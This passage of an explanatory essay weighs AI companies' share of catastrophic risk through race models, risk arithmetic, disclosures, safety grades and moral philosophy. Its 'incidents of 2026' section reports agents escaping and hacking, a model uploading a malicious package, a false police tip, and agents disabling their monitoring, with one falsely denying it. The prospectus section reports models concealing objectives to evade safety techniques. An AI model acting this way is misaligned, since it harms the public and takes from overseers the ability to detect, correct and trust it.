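| Cloud providers | They run the data centres where developers train and operate models | Customers can often switch to a competitor |
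| Investors | They pay for chips and staff, and expect growth in return | Most hold small stakes and have little say over safety |
| Deployers | They connect models to customers, tools and important systems | They depend on what developers offer |
| Open-weight releasers | They give everyone a model that nobody can recall or monitor | Their models trail the best closed ones by some months |
| States | They set the rules, buy AI for their armed forces and compete with each other | They mostly act through companies |

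One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains models and sells products that use them, so its contribution to the risk is larger than it would appear from a list of separate industries.

The actors with the most control are not always the ones that experts hold most responsible, so a chip maker can be a good place to intervene even if it is not much to blame. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave infrastructure providers comparatively little responsibility. But Scher and colleagues, who want the United States and China to lead an international halt to the development of superintelligence, build their plan around chips. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips that few companies can make, so governments could find out where the chips are and what they are used for. Under the plan, no one could keep more than 16 top-end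 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Scher and colleagues also argue that no developer can end the danger by stopping alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. On this account, states contribute a large part of the risk, because only they could stop all developers at once.

To estimate a company's share of the risk, one has to subtract the risk that would exist anyway. Suppose that over ten years the chance of a biological attack that kills a million people is 1% without a certain model and 3% with it. The developer adds 2 percentage points. If companies selling DNA checked their customers well enough to halve both figures, the same model would add only 1 point, even though its developer had changed nothing.

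Companies' shares of the risk also need not add up to 100%. Suppose a disaster requires one particular chip maker, one particular developer and either of two cloud providers. Removing the chip maker or the developer would prevent the disaster, so each accounts for all of the risk. Removing just one cloud provider would not, because the other would take its place, so each cloud provider accounts for none. The shares add up to 200%, with nothing assigned to the cloud providers even though the disaster could not happen without at least one of them.

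Game theorists use the Shapley value to avoid this. They consider all 24 orders in which the four companies could join the project, and in each order they assign the disaster to the company whose arrival makes it possible. That company is the chip maker in 10 orders, the developer in 10, and each of the two cloud providers in 2, so the shares are about 42%, 42%, 8% and 8%.

The Shapley value is a fair way to split a bill, such as the one for a compensation fund. But to predict what would happen if one company stopped, we need to compare outcomes with and without that company, even though this lets each cloud provider shift responsibility to the other. The replaceability argument also depends on that comparison.

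### How competition lowers safety

A company can also add to the risk by changing what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Safety lowers the score because precautions are costly and slow development down, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains when it restates the model.

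The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as planned, so a level of 0.9 means a 10% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies, A and B, do not know how capable either of them is, and µ and e both equal 1. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If A lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.536. A therefore gains by cutting safety, and B then does better by matching the cut than by keeping complete safety.

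| Choices | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0% |
| A at 0.9, B at 1 | 0.536 | 0.405 | 6% |
| Both at 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 10% |
| Both at 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |

The cuts continue until both companies reach 0.5. If one company then moved to 0.4, its expected payoff would fall to 0.238, and if it moved to 0.6, its payoff would fall to 0.243, so neither has a reason to move. Each company's expected payoff is now half what it was at the start, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, even though neither company wanted this or made a mistake.

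The general formula follows from weighing the gain from a small cut against its cost. With n teams, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level that all the teams share. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost are equal when:

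s = µ / (e × n)

If the result is more than 1, the companies choose complete safety. Halving the enmity between the two companies raises s from 0.5 to 1 and removes the risk. Adding companies increases the risk. With enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with three companies and 80% with five.

These percentages illustrate how a race works and are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of µ and e. They do show that the total risk grows as more companies join the race, while each company's own contribution shrinks. When a third company joins, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, even though the newcomer is no more reckless than the others. If one of five companies leaves, the risk falls only from 80% to 75%.

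Armstrong and colleagues also found that if the two companies in the example could see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions. This complicates the case for making companies more open, but the result depends on the model having a single round, in which each company chooses once and cannot respond to what the other does.

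In newer models, firms can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. A firm continues as long as further progress would raise its profits proportionally faster than it raises the chance of disaster. If another month of work would add 3% to profits and carry a 1% chance of disaster, the firm continues. At a 4% chance, it would prefer to stop, but only if its rival stopped too. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the profit. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster occurs.

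*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk is low, the firms always race. In a middle range, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Openness therefore helps in this model, which seems the better guide to an industry where companies watch each other for years.

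This is only partly reassuring, because the firms in the model care about a disaster only as a loss of their own profits and ignore deaths among the public. A firm could therefore rationally keep racing at a level of risk that the public would never accept.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that companies will race however large the shared disaster might be, because coming second is worth so little. Much of its disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh seems to depend on what a company has left if it holds back. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the company keeps earning from its existing technology. If investors or customers would abandon it instead, the more pessimistic model fits better.

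Company leaders' statements in 2026 suggest that they see a coordination problem. In January, when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI committed his company to one of the proposals, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Such statements are easy to make, and they don't show that anyone would stop. But Joe Benton, a former Anthropic safety researcher, wrote at the same time that many people doing this work felt their companies were "trapped in a race".

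AI companies in a race still contribute to the risk. Each one faces pressure from its competitors and also puts pressure on them, so an estimate of the risk it adds has to include the risk created when competitors skip precautions to keep up with it.

### How small a contribution still counts?

In a crowded field, one company's contribution may be a fraction of a percentage point. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people is 10%, and one company accounts for a hundredth of it. The company adds 0.1 percentage points, or 1 chance in 1,000:

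0.001 × 1,000,000 deaths = 1,000 expected deaths

Suppose a company's contribution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. In the other 999 cases, the contribution makes no difference and no one dies because of it. Averaged over all 1,000 cases, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. If the disaster killed all eight billion people, the same probability would give 8 million expected deaths.

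A company's share of the risk is a poor guide to whether its contribution matters. Suppose a disaster that would kill a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. A company responsible for half of that chance adds only half an expected death. A company responsible for 1% of the chance would add more if the disaster were over 50 times as likely. The definition of a catastrophic risk actor should therefore depend on how much probability the company adds, not on its percentage of the total.

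The calculation should also subtract any risk the company removes. AI can find flaws in software before attackers do, and one company's safety research can help its rivals. If the company above removes 0.04 points of risk, it adds 0.06 points overall, or 600 expected deaths. The calculation should leave out benefits such as new medicines and economic growth, because they don't make a catastrophe less likely. They may justify running a risk, so they belong in the decision about what to do with the company.

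How much risk to accept from an AI company is partly a moral choice. One ceiling that AI safety researchers are discussing is 0.25% for all the existential risk a company creates over its lifetime. The argument for tolerating that much is that delay could also mean more deaths, since about 0.7% of the world's people die each year and advanced AI might save some of them. Still, if an existential catastrophe killed everyone alive, a 0.25% chance of it would amount to 20 million expected deaths, more than a third of the number who die in a normal year.

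If each company has its own risk ceiling, the total permitted risk rises with the number of companies. Nine developers that each reached a 0.25% ceiling would together create a risk of about 2.2%, if their risks were independent. A limit for the whole industry would avoid this. If nine companies split a 0.25% limit equally, each would be allowed a risk of about 1 in 3,600, or 2.2 million expected deaths.

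The ceiling limits how much risk is allowed, so the threshold for calling a company a catastrophic risk actor should be lower. A company that creates a 0.1% existential risk could qualify while staying under the ceiling, just as a factory may need a licence even if its emissions are within the law.

No existing method can tell a risk of 0.2% from one of 0.3%. Estimates from serious people range from a small fraction of 1% to more than 20%, even allowing for their different thresholds, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A company would probably be unable to prove that its risk was below the ceiling, and critics would probably be unable to prove that it was above.

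## What do the companies know about the danger, and how do they act on it?

Nobody can yet measure how much risk an AI company adds, but anyone can compare what the company has written about the danger with what it did. Anthropic has written the most, partly because an American company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) listing what could go wrong before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). In SpaceX's prospectus, they fill 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%.

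### Anthropic's prospectus

In the filing's best-known sentence, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", by its own staff and others, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic confirms here that it knows about the concerns, but it doesn't say whether it shares them or give a probability.

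Anthropic was more direct about its existing models. It told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and that people had got round its safeguards before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also admitted its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, sometimes by concealing their objectives. It said its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

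Anthropic's models also write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with the wrong goals, could undermine this work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. In the worst case, such a model would help design the tests that its successor has to pass.

The company also warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. This bears on the criterion of private gain with public loss. Suppose an AI disaster killed a million people and the company responsible owed each family $1 million. The bill would be $1 trillion, about 12 times the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public. Anthropic's market value was above $1 trillion in November, but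 it would be unlikely to stay that high after such a disaster. Shareholders would lose their investment and owe nothing more, so other people would bear most of the loss.

### What company leaders have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the odds in several ways. Nolan reports that he has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The same month, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he believed AI could kill everyone. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was calling the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". So8res is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence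 Research Institute and a critic of the companies. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

The first and last of these statements are consistent only if Amodei thinks the industry may well choose badly. For example, if the chance of disaster were 1% when companies choose well and 40% when they choose badly, an overall estimate of 15% would imply a 36% chance that they choose badly.

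The State of AI reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10% and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Leaders of other frontier companies have voiced similar fears, some long before they had powerful models to sell. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, said in March 2024 the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%.

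Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has sounded less alarmed. In July 2017 he called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible". But in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

None of these companies could plausibly claim to be unaware of the idea of an AI catastrophe, but it is harder to establish how deeply they have absorbed it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Fortune (2026). He thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible. This is one former employee's impression. If it is right, the two companies behave in much the same way despite quite different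 levels of understanding.

### What large companies leave out

Most big technology companies have written far less than Anthropic about these dangers. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which AI risks they acknowledged. The sample was the 100 companies with the highest market value in December 2025 and 100 drawn at random from the next 900.

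The researchers searched each company's website in early 2026, then used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. They also emailed the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. They kept 539 of almost 14,000 search results, including an annual report from every company. A language model compared each relevant passage with a list of 24 AI risks, and a person checked every classification. A company got credit for acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or mattered, even without describing a response.

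Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The rest mostly wrote about familiar problems. The table shows their answers alongside the probabilities from the same team's expert survey for the five risks the experts considered most severe.

| Risk | Experts' average probability of catastrophe by late 2030 | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% |
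| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% |

Thirteen of the 100 companies develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged that AI can discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged misalignment.

A company that doesn't report a risk may still know about it. Google DeepMind's staff publish research on misalignment, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies left to choose will report the risks that threaten their own finances and neglect those that mainly harm everyone else. A discrimination lawsuit is a familiar expense for a listed company, whereas the harm from a global AI race would fall mostly on other people.

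The sample also left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which are among the companies that matter most, because they had no publicly traded shares in December 2025. The sample had only 13 developers, so adding OpenAI and Anthropic would have raised the share from 15% to 27% if both had acknowledged misalignment. Anthropic's prospectus also mentions AI's potential to "concentrate power and wealth", a risk that none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged.

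Seventy-one of the 100 companies described some kind of safeguard but rarely said which risk it addressed. So even when a company acknowledged a risk, readers could seldom tell how it was responding.

### Warning, legal caution or marketing?

People disagree about why Anthropic makes these admissions. They might be sincere warnings, or lawyers might have insisted on them. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decision-making, argued in April 2026 that such warnings work as marketing.

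The law explains much of the wording. Investors can sue a company that hid a known danger, so its lawyers have good reason to mention every danger they can think of. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed the end of civilisation as a risk for lawyers to word weeks before the prospectus appeared. But SpaceX had the same legal duty and used fewer than half as many pages, although it builds rockets as well as AI. The law also does not explain Hubinger's estimate, which nobody required him to publish.

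Some evidence also supports the marketing explanation. Ortutay describes AI's enormous risk, together with its enormous potential, as Anthropic's main selling point. Warning that a product might end the world makes the product sound powerful and the company sound responsible. The State of AI pointed out that talking about extinction had for years done Anthropic little harm while helping it stand out from its rivals. The marketing explanation fits a prospectus less well, because officers and directors sign it and can face claims if it misleads investors. Customers also seem unlikely to be attracted by the statement that Anthropic may be losing the ability to measure its models' alignment.

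If the warnings are sincere, we should expect the company to give something up for them. Anthropic did so in one dispute, when it lost a contract for refusing to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. This shows that Anthropic will give up business for a principle, but not that it will do the same to prevent a disaster that its own chief executive has given at least a 10% chance. So8res argues that a company whose leaders hold such beliefs should be doing everything in its power to change the circumstances that force it to race.

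All three explanations are probably true of some statements. But to judge what a company knew, it helps to separate its predictions from its observations, because a lawyer or an advertiser can easily add a hypothetical disaster to a document. Anthropic's statement that "People have circumvented our safeguards" is about the past, and the company must have known whether it was true. Either it was false and Anthropic misled its investors, or it was true and Anthropic meets the knowledge criterion, whatever its motive for writing it down.

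This also distinguishes Anthropic from the oil companies that kept their own climate findings quiet. Anthropic's critics mostly object to its conduct, accusing it of carrying on despite what it has said about the danger.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes the broadest comparison of the companies' conduct. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, test results and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the Institute averaged the grades.

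| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety framework | Existential safety | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D |
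| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | Not rated |

The industry as a whole was weakest on existential safety, a grade that covers a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, its monitoring of its own systems and its research. The reviewers called the existing attempts "entirely inadequate".

Some of the criticisms are specific. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its own Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that ties release decisions to safety thresholds, so the company could release a model that had failed one. Meta enforces an agreement that stops people from criticising the company, which makes its whistleblowing policy weaker than it looks on paper.

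The overall grade depends partly on weights that reviewers chose, so two reviewers who agreed on every fact about Anthropic could still give it different grades. Anthropic received a D+ for existential safety, a B+ for sharing information and a B for governance. If existential safety counted for half, and the other five areas split the rest equally, Anthropic's letter grades would average about 2.05, or a C, and OpenAI's about 1.8, or a C-. For someone interested mainly in catastrophe, the existential safety grade is probably more useful than the overall grade.

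Companies also earn credit for openness. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades draw largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. A careful but secretive company would therefore do badly. None of the three companies with an F returned the questionnaire, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Another is endorsing an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the Institute organised. The Institute campaigns on AI risk, and a company loses some marks for rejecting its view of the danger.

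SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, looks more narrowly at what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is in charge. In SaferAI's ratings from earlier in 2025, Anthropic came first with 35%, ahead of OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Its founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored low despite some good safety research because the company's policies contained few firm commitments.

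Both systems rank Anthropic first, but the top-ranked company is not necessarily safe. The Institute's reviewers apply what it calls absolute standards, so a C+ reflects more than how a company compares with the others. But the grade measures the quality of a company's precautions, and the danger also depends on how powerful its models are.

Suppose company A's models would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe without precautions, and its precautions remove 80% of that risk. Company B's weaker models would have a 0.1% chance, and its precautions remove only 10% of it. A deserves a much better grade for its precautions, yet it still poses a 0.2% risk, more than twice B's 0.09%. The same could be true of real companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have both the best grades and the most capable models.

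Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely, roughly one in a billion hours of flight. Showing that the aircraft is safer than its competitors is not enough. No one can yet make a comparable calculation for an AI model, which is one reason for the companies' low grades on existential safety.

### The incidents of 2026

The grades predate a series of incidents in which AI systems went beyond their developers' limits. In the July escape at OpenAI, the agents hacked the platform Hugging Face. ABC News reported that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations on their own during tests. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

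On 18 July another Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in a homicide investigation. In October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had disabled their own monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

None of these incidents came close to causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and the police system marked the false tip as spam. They are more informative about control, because a company cannot stop a system if it does not know something has gone wrong. OpenAI took days to discover the July escape. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

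To their credit, the companies published many of these failures themselves, and several happened in tests designed to find such behaviour. But outsiders cannot know how many failures the companies missed. After the summer of 2026, no frontier company can reasonably call this kind of behaviour unforeseeable, which raises the standard for judging its later actions.

### Promises to pause

By then several companies had already weakened their promises. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a commitment to pause development, alone if necessary, if the company's safeguards could not keep up with its models. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to the newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, the company reasoned that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind the others and do little to reduce the overall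 risk. The newsletter presents this as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives everyone a reason to loosen their commitments further.

This is the same pressure as in the race model, where a company does better by cutting safety when its rival does. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or cancelled their promises to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited competitors as the reason.

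Anthropic's decision can be defended, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives the public false comfort, and withdrawing it beforehand may be more honest. But a promise to stop alone was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, provided that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger or end a pause, so a company can sincerely support one without ever having to carry it out.

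Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that even Anthropic's first policy focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on harm from existing products. In her view, the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. On this view, the February change mattered less than it seemed, because the policy had always neglected present harms.

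### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

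The signatories included Nobel laureates, safety researchers, advocates of open models, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, so they are unlikely to all have the same complaint. Some also have business interests in the matter. Igor Babuschkin, for example, runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' three charges. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. Anthropic's prospectus, which describes both the danger and the growing share of research that the models perform, supports part of this charge. Hashim and colleagues wrote in November that, depending on whom you ask, AI might be able to train a more powerful successor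 by itself as soon as the following summer.

The organisers also accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety policy, which it clearly did. Three of its main rivals did the same, but the organisers' statement criticises Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. The evidence is less clear for their remaining charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The Future of Life Institute criticised Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI for commercial conduct and positions on legislation that did not match their leaders' reassuring words, but it did not name Anthropic. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, nevertheless signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers who had just given Anthropic the highest grade.

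That is consistent, because a company can have the best precautions in its industry and still fall short of what its product requires. But the statement is mostly about a gap between words and conduct, and hypocrisy makes a catastrophe more likely only if the safety reputation brings in money, staff or political trust that Anthropic uses to develop AI faster than it otherwise could. That is plausible for a company that has just raised $81 billion, though nobody has measured how much of the money its reputation attracted.

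### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic had answered similar accusations in September, after Coxon resigned. A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which it had removed a commitment seven months earlier.

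Amodei gave a fuller defence on 30 November. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, so a careful company can reduce the total risk by existing. He says Anthropic's safety methods spread when it publishes them, and its good practices put pressure on rivals. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

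Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else. Whether Anthropic lowers the total risk therefore depends on whether the strategy's benefits outweigh the harm from that acceleration. His evidence on recruitment shows that companies copy each other's practices, but it doesn't measure that harm. The February decision weakens his argument, because Anthropic dropped a safety practice after rivals failed to match it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

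In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Gangwar reports that the start moved from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports Amodei as saying that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that only delays a release can keep using the finished model internally, including to build the next one.

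The six-week delay was short, but it was about a third of the four months by which the best closed models led the best open-weight ones in early 2026, and Anthropic's closest American rivals are less than four months behind. Investors did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought the delay too small to matter, or they may value a reputation for caution. In either case, this much restraint hurt Anthropic less than the argument for dropping the pause commitment had implied.

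Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. At present the effect would be modest, since two weeks adds about 8% to a generation that takes six months. But if AI research sped up until a generation took only two weeks, the wait would double the time. If Anthropic kept to the rule, it would therefore slow the company most during very rapid AI progress, which is what its critics worry about most.

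Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In September, Karpf had already objected to letting Amodei set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares based on a possible $30 trillion market.

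Amodei partly accepts the objection. He proposes laws that would require independent testing and block the training or release of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, who could check whether the company uses its six weeks as it said it would.

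## Can a company be blamed for a risk it does not intend and others might create anyway?

The leaders of frontier AI companies have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they have kept building it. Most people would blame a person who kept building a machine after warning that it was dangerous. A company is a harder case because it has no conscience of its own, has not caused a catastrophe so far, and can often point to rivals who would build the same technology.

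### Can a company do wrong?

*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) gives three conditions for holding anyone responsible, developed from earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit. The responsible party must be a moral agent, able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and to act on that judgement. Dogs pursue goals but cannot judge them morally, so we don't hold them responsible for what they do. The party must also have the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to that information, and it must have the freedom and control to choose.

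A frontier AI company plausibly meets these conditions. Its board and safety staff can debate whether to release a model and then hold it back, and nobody has better access to information about its models. Freedom is the most doubtful condition, since many people in the industry feel trapped in a race, but companies under strong pressure can still choose. Anthropic lost a military contract rather than drop its limits on surveillance and weapons, later put off training a model for six weeks, and survived both decisions.

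Individualists think that only individual people can be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes some who doubt that a group can be an agent at all, and others who object to blaming groups on moral grounds, for example because innocent members would share the blame. In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Quinton argued that talk of a group's beliefs is only a metaphor. In his example, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that most workers are.

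List accepts that this may be true of a social class, which has no way of making decisions. But a company can make decisions, and economists routinely explain what firms do by treating each one as a single agent with goals. A group can also reach a decision that none of its members supports. List's example is a court with three judges, but the same could happen on a committee that decides whether to release an AI model.

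| | Are the tests reliable? | Do the safeguards work? | Can staff monitor the model? | Would this person release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to release a model whenever each of the three questions gets a majority of yes votes, it can release a model that every member of the committee would have held back. It makes more sense to say that the company made a bad decision than to blame whoever wrote the rule, who may have had good reasons for it and may have left years ago.

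Haksar (1998) argues in *Moral agents* that a collective such as the International Monetary Fund cannot deserve to suffer, because it has no feelings of its own. This is a good objection to the idea that a guilty company ought to suffer. But we also blame people to get an explanation, compensation or a change in behaviour, and a company can provide all of these.

### The problem of many hands

In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operating company had terrible safety standards. One commentator, whom List quotes, described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Yet no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match the scale of the disaster.

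The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contribute to an outcome "the problem of many hands." It could easily arise at an AI company. Suppose one engineer loosens a filter because it blocks honest customers, another shortens a test to meet a manager's deadline, and a third misreads an alert on a night shift. Each mistake might be small and forgivable, but together they could let a terrorist use the model to design a weapon.

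Voting creates a similar puzzle. Suppose nine directors vote 7 to 2 to release a dangerous model. None of the seven could have changed the result alone, so if we blame people only for the difference they made, nobody is to blame. List discusses a weaker test, which lawyers call NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Five votes are enough to release the model, and any group of five yes votes would fall short if one were removed. Each of the seven yes votes belongs to such a group, so all seven directors contributed.

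Blaming the company can fill any remaining gap in responsibility, but List warns against assuming that somebody must be responsible just because we want someone to be. If pedestrians in a town centre happen to converge and cause a stampede, there may be no one to blame. The AI industry as a whole is more like those pedestrians than like the ferry company, because it has no procedure for making decisions together. If a race between AI companies ended in disaster, each company would have to answer for its own part, but it would be a mistake to blame the industry as though it had chosen to race.

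### Is a risk wrong if no harm follows?

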